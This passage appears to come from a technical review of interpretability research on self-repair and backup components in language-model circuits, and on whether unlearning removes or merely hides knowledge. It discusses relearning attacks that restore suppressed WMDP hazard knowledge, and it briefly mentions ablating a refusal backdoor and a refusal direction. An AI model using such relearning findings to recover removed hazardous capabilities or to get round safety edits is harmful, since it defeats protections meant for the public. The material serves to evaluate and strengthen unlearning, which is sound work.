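| Mean of the pair | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 1 or 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation here pushes the true statement's signal past a full reversal and doubles the false statement's signal, so it removes neither. Resampling at random from the same two statements would give a dose of either +1 or −1, so it would change nothing half the time and reverse the signal the other half. Ahmad and colleagues argue that uncontrolled doses explain some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair. Mean ablation is safer on average but can miss the intended dose on individual prompts. For one of the two IOI name movers they examined, 40% of prompt pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to +1.

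### The dose law

At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution E of a later neuron or other direction. E is the amount by which the model's margin for the right verdict falls when that neuron takes its value from the partner statement. Between −1 and +1, they found that E roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ measures how strongly the signal changes the contribution. They call a direction with negative γ a counterweight and one with positive γ a relay.

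One counterweight in Gemma contributed about −2.1 in the intact model, which counted against the right verdict. With the core fully swapped, it contributed about +1.1. A line through these two points has a slope of −1.6 and an own term of −0.5, which is the neuron's predicted contribution at a dose of zero. Removing the signal would therefore raise its contribution by 1.6. A deletion study would record this increase as self-repair, even though the neuron's contribution would still count against the right verdict.

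Of the 81 downstream directions tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. These 68 directions respond to the core, but a nonzero slope doesn't prove that the response is linear. Better evidence for linearity comes from doses of +½ and −½, which the researchers ran after fitting the line. The line's predictions for these doses were typically off by 9% of a direction's range. Those doses lie between the fitted points, though, so a gentle curve might have predicted the results equally well, and the response levels off past a full swap. The researchers had also chosen directions whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is little evidence about the rest of the model.

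The law also held for much of the IOI circuit. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped two name movers in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads they tested followed it, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next largest. L11H10's response was curved at first, but it became nearly straight when the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, so the curve had come from the interaction between these two suppressors.

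### Whether compensators already oppose the signal

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation exists before any ablation, as a counterweight that opposes the core's signal in the intact model. They argue that an ablation only releases that opposition.

The account fits copy suppression and erasing neurons very well. The fit is less obvious for backup heads, since many of them do almost nothing in the intact model, but the equation allows for this. A head with an own term of 0.13 and a slope of −0.13 contributes zero when the signal is intact and 0.13 when the signal is gone. It looks dormant only because its own term and the signal's effect cancel. In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, this amounts to replacing the repair switch with f = u − x, which gives the same outputs in both states. Erasure and repair then have the same slope and differ only in the own term.

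Such a head is still a backup in practice, because it contributes only after the ablation. But the dose experiments suggest that it doesn't need to detect damage, since it responds to a weaker signal as it would on any prompt where the signal happened to be weak. In all four models, the researchers could also partly predict the size of a direction's slope, but not its sign, from the weights alone. They did this by checking how closely the core's output vector matched what the direction reads.

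Independent evidence suggests that opposition is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' outputs was about −0.2. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and the relationship was nearly linear. When they removed the output, some layers, mostly early ones, instead wrote in the direction of the missing output. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining.

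However, GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first found self-repair, doesn't show this pattern, so correction between neighboring layers can't be the general cause. The dose experiments also cover only one true-or-false task and one circuit in a small model. Ahmad and colleagues accept that components that actually switch on after damage may exist elsewhere. They also conjecture that released counterweights cause behavior to partly return after a refusal direction is ablated, but they haven't tested this.

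### Why the estimates for normalization differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization, compared with the earlier estimate of about 30%. The figures measure different things:

| Study | Intervention | What the percentage is a share of | Share due to normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rushing and Nanda | Resampling one head on general text | The head's direct effect | About 30% |
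| Gupta and colleagues | Zeroing ten heads in GPT-2 XL on IOI | All measured repair | About 14% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping one or two neurons on true-or-false questions | The change in one later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

Deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream, which lets normalization amplify the remaining logits. Swapping in another activation may not shorten it, and a large dose can even lengthen it. In half of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, normalization would have changed the neuron's contribution in the opposite direction from the change they observed.

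In Rushing and Nanda's formula, normalization also multiplies the whole logit, which may be 10 or more. In the dose study, it multiplies a single neuron's contribution, which is much smaller. The 4.5% is also the largest value among three example neurons, each from a different model. It shows that normalization didn't create those counterweights, but it doesn't refute the 30%, and Ahmad and colleagues say their check doesn't apply to deletion.

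### Interpreting failed and successful ablations

An ablation that barely changes the output is weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant. Later components may have replaced its contribution, or they may have been canceling it all along.

If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, other components may be compensating for its ablation. A small direct effect doesn't rule out compensation, though. A head that only supplies information to other heads has no direct effect on the answer, and another head might supply the same information once the first is ablated. Researchers can run a stronger test by holding the responding components at their normal values, as Gupta and colleagues did. They can also ablate the component and its backups together, if they can find the backups.

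Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair in circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so ablation will still identify most of them when self-repair offsets only part of its effect. This argument is reasonable when repair is partial, but it would have failed in the three smaller Pythia models, where repair was complete on average and the heads that retrieve the name appeared to have no role.

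The total effect of an ablation already includes how later components responded to it, so if the behavior is absent from the output, compensation in the same forward pass has failed to restore it. For example, deleting a small set of neurons nearly eliminated the refusal backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B. That result already included any compensation by the rest of the model, so the hydra effect is no reason to expect the backdoor to return on those same prompts while the edit stays in place.

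A behavior that an ablation removes on the tested prompts might still return on other inputs. Compensation varies a lot from token to token, so it could be too weak to restore the behavior on those prompts but strong enough on others. A new prompt may also use a path that the ablation didn't touch. The behavior could even return later in the same response, because each generated token becomes part of the next input. Testing only the first token therefore doesn't cover the rest of the response.

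Even if the remaining components do not restore the behavior in a single forward pass, later training could strengthen them enough to bring it back.

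## Finding backup components before calling a circuit complete

A circuit can explain the intact model well and still leave out parts that keep the behavior going once someone deletes it. Gong and colleagues measured this gap on the IOI task. On their prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 2.57 higher than the wrong one. They zeroed the three name movers, then the eight backup heads, then all eleven together:

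| Heads zeroed | Drops from zeroing each head alone, added up | Drop from zeroing them together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

When tested separately, each group seems to account for only 11% or 12% of the margin. Together they account for half of it, 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Random sets of the same size showed no such excess.

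Even then, the other half of the margin remains and the model still ranks the right name higher on 71% of prompts, so parts of the model outside these eleven heads also matter. Removing the name movers raises the backups' direct contribution to the margin by 1.11, but it raises the combined contribution of all the other heads by 1.17, partly because the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less.

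Wang and colleagues found the backups by turning off the name movers, repeating their search, and taking the eight heads that most directly influenced the answer. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two others copy both names equally, and the last two mostly copy "John", the wrong name. A search for heads that look like name movers would have missed half of the backups.

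### Why single ablations miss a backup

In the OR gate described earlier, either head A or head B can supply the answer. Add a head C that has nothing to do with the task. Let a and b be 1 when A and B are on and 0 when they are off. The answer's logit is

logit = 4 × (a + b − ab)

| Heads ablated | Logit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| A and B | 0 |

Ablating B alone has no effect, and neither does ablating C alone. Gradients don't distinguish B from C either. Many search methods save computation by estimating an ablation's effect from the slope of the output, but the slope with respect to b is 4(1 − a), which is zero while A is on, and the slope for C is also zero.

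Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model are not always enough to identify it as a backup. They construct a model with a main set S and two candidates, b and n, that match on all three quantities. Once S is off, ablating b changes the output but ablating n does not. Any score that uses only those three quantities must therefore give b and n the same value, even though only b is a backup.

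The proof assumes that a backup is completely inactive in the intact model, but real backups show some activity. The IOI backups contribute 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and they attend to "Mary" about six times as strongly as other heads do. Someone who already understands name movers could use that attention pattern to find the backups, but it wouldn't help with a behavior whose mechanism is unknown.

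*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts connections into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, where contributions add up. Another way to search for them is to start from a corrupted run and restore parts of it. This finds OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. In the example, restoring either A or B to a run where both are off raises the logit from 0 to 4, so the search finds both. Starting from a clean run and corrupting parts of it finds AND and ADDER gates but at most part of an OR gate. Comparing the results of both searches separates the three types.

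Restoring clean activations works when both components in a pair are active in the clean run. A backup that stays inactive until the main heads fail has little clean activation to restore, so finding it requires switching off the main heads.

### Conditional co-ablation

That is the idea behind Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation. It needs a main set S that the researcher has already identified:

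1. Run the intact model on some prompts and save the logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate all of S together and save the new logits as a second baseline.
4. With S still off, ablate each remaining head as well and measure the change from the second baseline.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

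The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, so it counts as no change. In the OR example, suppose the answer has a probability of 50%. Ablating B changes nothing with A on, but lowers the answer's logit by 4 with A off. The weighted variance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4, so B's score is 4, while C's is zero.

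The method subtracts step 2 because some heads have large effects whether or not S is on. It also captures interactions with several members of S at once. If a head matters only when all three name movers are off, testing it with one name mover off at a time would miss it. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 evaluations after the first baseline. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, it took six minutes on one GPU.

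### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues checked where the eight known backups fell in each ranking. The score below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head with the name movers off | 0.758 |
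| Growth between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. The best gradient method scored 0.938 when the researchers computed it in both states and took the difference. The result also held under mean and resample ablation.

Despite its score of 0.941, the ranking places only four of the eight known backup heads in its top eight, and about six in its top twenty. Deleting just the top eight would therefore leave half of the known backups in place. Some of the other high-ranked heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't list.

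The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by their influence after the name movers were turned off. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five heads based on attention patterns, copying behavior and small direct contributions, all measured in the intact model. Growth scored 0.983 on this list and single ablation 0.444, so the circularity doesn't explain the result.

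The ranking depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers removed the matched wrong sets described earlier instead of the name movers, the method scored about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Removing irrelevant heads as well hurt the score more than leaving out some of the right ones. The method still scored 0.94 when they removed just one of the three name movers, but 0.74 when they removed all three plus four irrelevant heads.

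The backups also respond gradually. As the researchers reduced the name movers' output to zero in four equal steps, the damage from ablating a backup rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.104. This fits the view that compensating heads respond in proportion to a missing signal.

### Measuring completeness

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it responds to further ablations as the full model does. For a set K of the circuit's heads,

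incompleteness = |score of the circuit without K − score of the model without K|

In the OR example, a circuit that contains only A reproduces the intact model perfectly. After A is ablated, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, so the incompleteness is 4.

K is hard to choose because a 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets. For the IOI circuit, random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small mismatches. But when Wang and colleagues built K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, it reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference. The circuit was therefore far from complete even with eight backup heads, although the easier tests had not shown this.

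Gong and colleagues tested only one K, the three name movers. The circuit without backups had an incompleteness of 0.47. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered this to 0.24, adding the documented backups lowered it to 0.30, and adding eight random heads raised it to 0.50. Choosing heads by their effect with the name movers off gave the lowest incompleteness, 0.18, even though that ranking is much worse at identifying the known backups. Matching the model's response to one ablation is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

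The evidence from other models is weaker still. No one has documented backups in models outside the GPT-2 family, so Gong and colleagues tested how well eight of them copied repeated text after losing attention heads. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by the method being tested, then compared the damage with that from removing the same four and ten random heads. With the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, the damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as with random heads. This ratio averaged 6.7 across model families, compared with 6.9 for the best gradient method run on the intact model. The test measures total damage, so a head that already mattered in the intact model raises a method's score as much as a hidden backup does. The results show that conditional co-ablation selects heads that matter for copying, but not that it finds backups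 in these models better than ordinary methods would.

### A search that found no backup

Some behaviors may have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B continue "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. They measured each model's preference for a person as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

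Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components with a gradient method, then copied the top-ranked ones from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run until they recovered at least 85% of the difference in preference between the two runs. This took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. When they deleted this circuit and searched again, the best new circuit recovered less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. After they deleted only the 20 top-ranked connections, the best new circuit recovered at most 5.6%.

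Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong, compact backup under this search, but warn that a backup could be spread over many connections or need a different kind of search. One reason for caution is that the gradient method can miss backups when there is more than one. Deleting A gives B a nonzero slope, so a second search can find a single backup. But if B and another head, D, can both replace A, each again has a slope of zero while the other is on. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that simple gradient estimates miss OR gates entirely when the search works by corrupting a clean run. The animacy study averaged slopes over several points between the corrupted and clean activations, which helps only if B and D change together between those points.

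Another result makes it unlikely that the search overlooked a working backup. When Punzo and colleagues corrupted the 20 top-ranked connections and let the rest of the model respond, between 1.4% and 5.6% of the difference in preference remained. Any backup, compact or spread out, could have restored the preference in this test even if no one had found it.

The more serious limitation is that one of the most important of those connections runs from the token embeddings into the first MLP layer. The two sentences differ only in their verb, so cutting the verb's path near the start would also deprive any later backup of the information it needs. The name movers, by contrast, sit near the end of their circuit, and ablating them leaves the backups' inputs mostly intact. The animacy result is good evidence that information about the verb has no second route around the early connections, but it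 provides little evidence about whether later components can replace one another. Deleting only the later connections and then searching again would test whether they can.

### What a removal claim should report

Anyone who claims to have removed a behavior should report the effect of ablating all the components together as well as each one alone. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the individual effects suggests backups, as in the IOI task. Similarly, ablating all 30 heads in Wang's community in GPT-2 small reduced copying far more than ablating only its five known induction heads, although the other 25 heads do almost nothing individually.

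Joint ablation can also be necessary when there are no backups. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines heads that make vision-language models answer from prior knowledge when it conflicts with the image. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these, ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. But each head tested alone lowered the margin when ablated, so these effects may simply add up until the answer changes. Reporting margins as well as answers helps distinguish this case from dormant backups.

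If ablating two heads together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, that is evidence against their being backups. Jain and colleagues found this among pairs of sycophancy heads, yet they describe three of the heads as backups for one another. Ablating two OR-type backups together should do more damage than their separate effects predict. Heads that work in sequence would better explain the smaller effect, because once one is ablated, ablating the next does little further damage.

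The claim should also be backed by a second search, run with the removed set still off. Finding another circuit in the intact model is not a substitute. Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) searched GPT-2 for two IOI circuits while penalizing overlap. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96. With everything else zeroed, each circuit produces the right name every time. But deleting either one lowers accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing, with more than 90% of the other still in place. So, unlike the backup heads, neither circuit takes over when the other is deleted.

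Chance also affects which circuit a search returns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Circuits from the same model often had different connections but worked equally well on each other's inputs. The paper suggests keeping the connections that most searches select, which is sensible for explaining a behavior. Connections that only some searches select also matter for removal, because they may be interchangeable routes, and a deletion has to cover every route.

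Finally, researchers should test the edited model on inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Punzo and colleagues tried their animacy circuits on sentences from another dataset, with names of people and things as the possible answers. The full models chose the right kind of name 84% to 94% of the time, while the circuits alone did so 5% to 52% of the time. The models must therefore use other parts for these sentences, and those parts might preserve the behavior after the circuit is deleted. Testing this would require deleting the circuit and running the new sentences through the rest of the model.

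## Retraining tests that separate removed knowledge from hidden knowledge

A model that stops answering questions about a topic may still have the information in its weights. Test questions alone can't rule this out, because a wording nobody tried may elicit the answer.

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the edited model and check how much of the behavior returns. Recovered knowledge is hard to tell from new knowledge, because the training itself may supply the answers.

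### Standard unlearning methods

Researchers mostly apply these tests to machine unlearning, which trains a model to lose the material in a "forget set" while keeping its performance on a "retain set". The common methods differ in what they do with the forget set:

| Method | Training on the forget set |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the model's prediction error on the text |
| Gradient difference | Does the same, while lowering the error on the retain set |
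| Random incorrect answers | Trains the model on wrong answers to the same questions |
| Maximum entropy | Pushes the model toward giving all next tokens equal probability |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Treats the text as a response the model should avoid, compared with the original model |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Pushes activations at chosen layers toward a random direction, while keeping those on the retain set near their old values |

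RMU acts on internal activations, and the others act on the output. None of them first looks for the weights that store the material.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define complete removal by asking what would change if the fact were different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, a model trained on ordinary text would have slightly different weights. After complete removal, nothing in the weights should depend on which year is right:

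I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition suits only answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

No one can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

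1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts (T).
4. Test it on the remaining fifth (V).

Training on T can't teach the facts in V, so a large improvement on V must come from information the model still had. The test works if unlearning hid all the facts in a similar way, because training on T then undoes the hiding for V too.

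The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts came from dates of 20th-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The score is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

For RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answers, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was so strong that retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining restored much of the accuracy on event dates.

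The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, which gives a score of 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored 61.6%. It would still have recovered 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also tested the method on a model they knew still contained the information. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the target birthdays back to 83%, so the test can detect hidden facts even when only some of the birthdays are hidden.

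A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not reveal V. The test also doesn't suit general skills such as coding, because a skill is hard to divide into parts that don't help with one another.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compared its own method with RMU and another earlier method. None of the three withstood brief fine-tuning.

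### Why facts taught later are easier to remove

Researchers often invent facts, fine-tune a trained model on them, and then try to remove them. This lets the researchers fully control what the model has seen, but it can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

With the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the gradient difference and random incorrect answers methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, complete removal would therefore give about the same recovery rate as these two methods. Both methods had left most of the information in place when the facts came from pretraining.

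Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference is still a good reason to test unlearning on facts from pretraining.

### Concept neurons that returned after pruning

Deleting neurons doesn't prevent relearning either. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small models to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the labeling task. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed names and false alarms.

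| Model and neurons pruned | Intact | Pruned | After two passes through the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 |

In DistilBERT, the last of the six layers had the largest share of place-name neurons before pruning (22%). After retraining, layer 4 had the largest share (20%), and the last layer had 9%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly over the layers. Lo and colleagues also report a shift from layer 6 to layer 5 in DistilGPT2, but their figures for the intact model are inconsistent, with the last layer's share of place-name neurons given as 26% in one set and 7% in another.

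The concept tended to return in neurons that had already responded to something similar. One DistilBERT neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. These words are only loosely related, and Lo and colleagues warn against reading too much into the connection.

Self-repair can't explain this recovery. DistilBERT's score of 0.034 already includes any self-repair, so the remaining neurons could not do the task until training changed them.

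The result is also weak evidence about hidden knowledge, because the retraining data included thousands of labeled place names. It shows that a network's remaining neurons can quickly learn to represent a concept, whether or not they had kept any information about it. The neurons may also have been poorly chosen, at least in DistilGPT2, where pruning random neurons did far more damage than pruning those selected for place names.

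### Neurons that block a fact

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation for why unlearned facts return. They argue that unlearning often creates neurons that lower the probability of the right answer, while the neurons that raise it stay in place. They call the new ones "spurious unlearning neurons". To find them, they give each neuron an attribution score:

A = h × ∂P/∂h

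Here h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the right answer. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.2 scores +0.4, so it supports the answer. The measure covers units in the attention modules as well as the MLPs. With made-up scores, hiding and erasing a fact look like this:

| | Supporting neuron | Blocking neuron | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
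| Fact hidden | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Fact erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues therefore compared how far positive scores fell during unlearning with how far negative scores grew. For most of the methods they tested on Llama 3.2 3B, negative scores grew more than positive scores fell. The blocking units appeared mainly in the parts of attention that decide which earlier tokens a head attends to, which suggests that unlearning cuts off access to information about the subject.

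The scores also depend on how confident the model is. For a choice between two answers, the slope of a probability p with respect to the logits is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.21 at p = 0.3. A drop like this in an answer's probability can more than double both positive and negative scores, even if every neuron affects the logits as before. Some of the growth in negative scores may not come from new blockers, so the retraining results matter more.

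The proposed remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever a training step changes the negative scores. Training can then still lower the answer's probability by weakening its support, but it can't do so as easily by adding blockers. The table shows accuracy on facts about celebrities after retraining on either another 10% of the forget set or unrelated instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: other forgotten facts | Llama 3.2 3B: unrelated instructions | Qwen 2.5 3B: other forgotten facts | Qwen 2.5 3B: unrelated instructions |
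| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 23.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

SSIUU has the lowest score in every column, but small differences mean little. The questions have three options, so random guessing would give 33%. Every method starts at 0% because the researchers tested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. A model that had lost the facts could reach 33% just because retraining reshuffled its guesses, so scores below that don't show whether SSIUU removed more than NPO did.

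The middle layers provide better evidence for SSIUU. Yang and colleagues converted the activations in these layers into answer probabilities. In some layers, the model trained with gradient difference preferred the right answer to a wrong one only about 20% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must still have had information about the right answer to avoid it that often. The model trained with SSIUU preferred the right answer close to 50% of the time.

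### Why training reverses so much unlearning

Nobody can check whether a large model still contains a fact by reading its weights directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which this is possible. The networks learned to recognize combinations of true inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and the weights show which inputs belong to the same combination.

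After gradient ascent, the networks no longer recognized the target combination, but the weights that encoded it had hardly changed direction. Training on examples of the target restored recognition after a median of 7 passes through the data. Training only on other combinations restored it in 46% of cases. Kodama and colleagues found that the weights moved back along the line of the original edit instead of drifting at random.

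A new network was trained to imitate the old one on everything except the target, and it encoded the remaining combinations differently. Training the new network on other combinations never restored the target, but training it directly on the target did.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found something similar in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They sorted the directions in MLP activations by how much the activations vary along each one. Unlearning mostly changed the few directions with the most variation, called the dominant components. Retraining then often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes along minor components.

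Their simplified theory predicts that

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the amount of retraining, and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it should reverse only about 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the minor ones. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which pushes MLP outputs on the forget set away from their original directions, and with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts before and after Deeb and Roger's retraining test.

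| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Event dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MCU alone helps little, and most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to CIR brings accuracy after retraining close to the 25% expected from guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. A control on the cybersecurity questions supports the explanation, with accuracy after retraining at 31.6% when MCU removed the 32 most dominant directions and 37.6% when it removed 32 random ones.

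Even so, these scores may not mean the facts are gone. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor components as carrying information specific to individual samples. An edit confined to these components might hide each fact separately, in which case training on T may fail to reveal V.

### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A model can relearn removed material quickly because it was trained on related material. A model trained on a lot of biology, for example, will learn a new biological fact faster than one that wasn't. The right comparison is therefore with a model that had the same training except for the removed material, and that gets the same retraining.

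Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this comparison with models of 100 million parameters. They trained one on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A model with random initial weights, also trained to match the oracle's outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace.

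This is unusually clear evidence that a model's outputs can't show whether knowledge was removed, since the models behaved almost identically and differed mainly in what their weights had kept. The result was the same when the models were meant to forget multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues also found that training a new network to copy an unlearned model's outputs made relearning slower. A variant that only partly randomizes the old weights before the copying matched a model trained on filtered data at its strongest setting, while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

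The baseline matters because retraining can improve a model's accuracy even on questions whose answers it never learned. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it couldn't have known the answers. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions about other authors, probably because the right answers share patterns. Researchers could mistake the same improvement in an unlearned model for recovered knowledge.

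In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), a similar control on TOFU had the opposite result. Training the base model on the retraining text alone didn't improve its answers, so the recovery in the unlearned model must have come from knowledge that unlearning hadn't removed. The two studies used different training text and question formats, so researchers need to run the control for each test.

Question format can also change the result of a retraining test. After retraining, the unlearned models in the study by Feng and colleagues regained most of their accuracy on WMDP biology when scored by the probabilities of the letters A to D. They recovered much less when scored by the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially those unlearned with NPO. The method used to score free-text answers seems to matter less. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared keyword matching, sentence similarity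 and a language model's judgment, and all three agreed almost perfectly.

With a never-trained model available, the recovery rate could become

(U − N) ÷ (O − N)

where U, O and N are the accuracies of the unlearned, original and never-trained models after the same retraining. If they score 72%, 80% and 40%, the ordinary recovery rate is 90%, but the corrected rate is 80%.

In image models, comparing relearning with that of a model never trained on the removed material can change the conclusion. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) found in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that several unlearning methods left image classifiers able to relearn a forgotten category, but only some of those classifiers relearned it better than a matched model trained without it. In *UNO* (2025), unlearned image generators relearned less than the never-trained model on handwritten digits but more on faces. An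 edit can therefore make a model harder to retrain than one that never knew the material, so slow relearning doesn't prove removal either.

### Detecting suppressed knowledge from activations

For a large language model, training a second copy without the material is usually too expensive. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for suppressed knowledge in the model's activations without retraining. They run the model on a question about Harry Potter, run it again with the identifying names replaced, and subtract the second activation from the first. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

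In all ten models tested, the differences were more tightly grouped for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors. This supports the idea, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world, while TOFU covers many unrelated authors. Some of TOFU's scatter may come from that variety.

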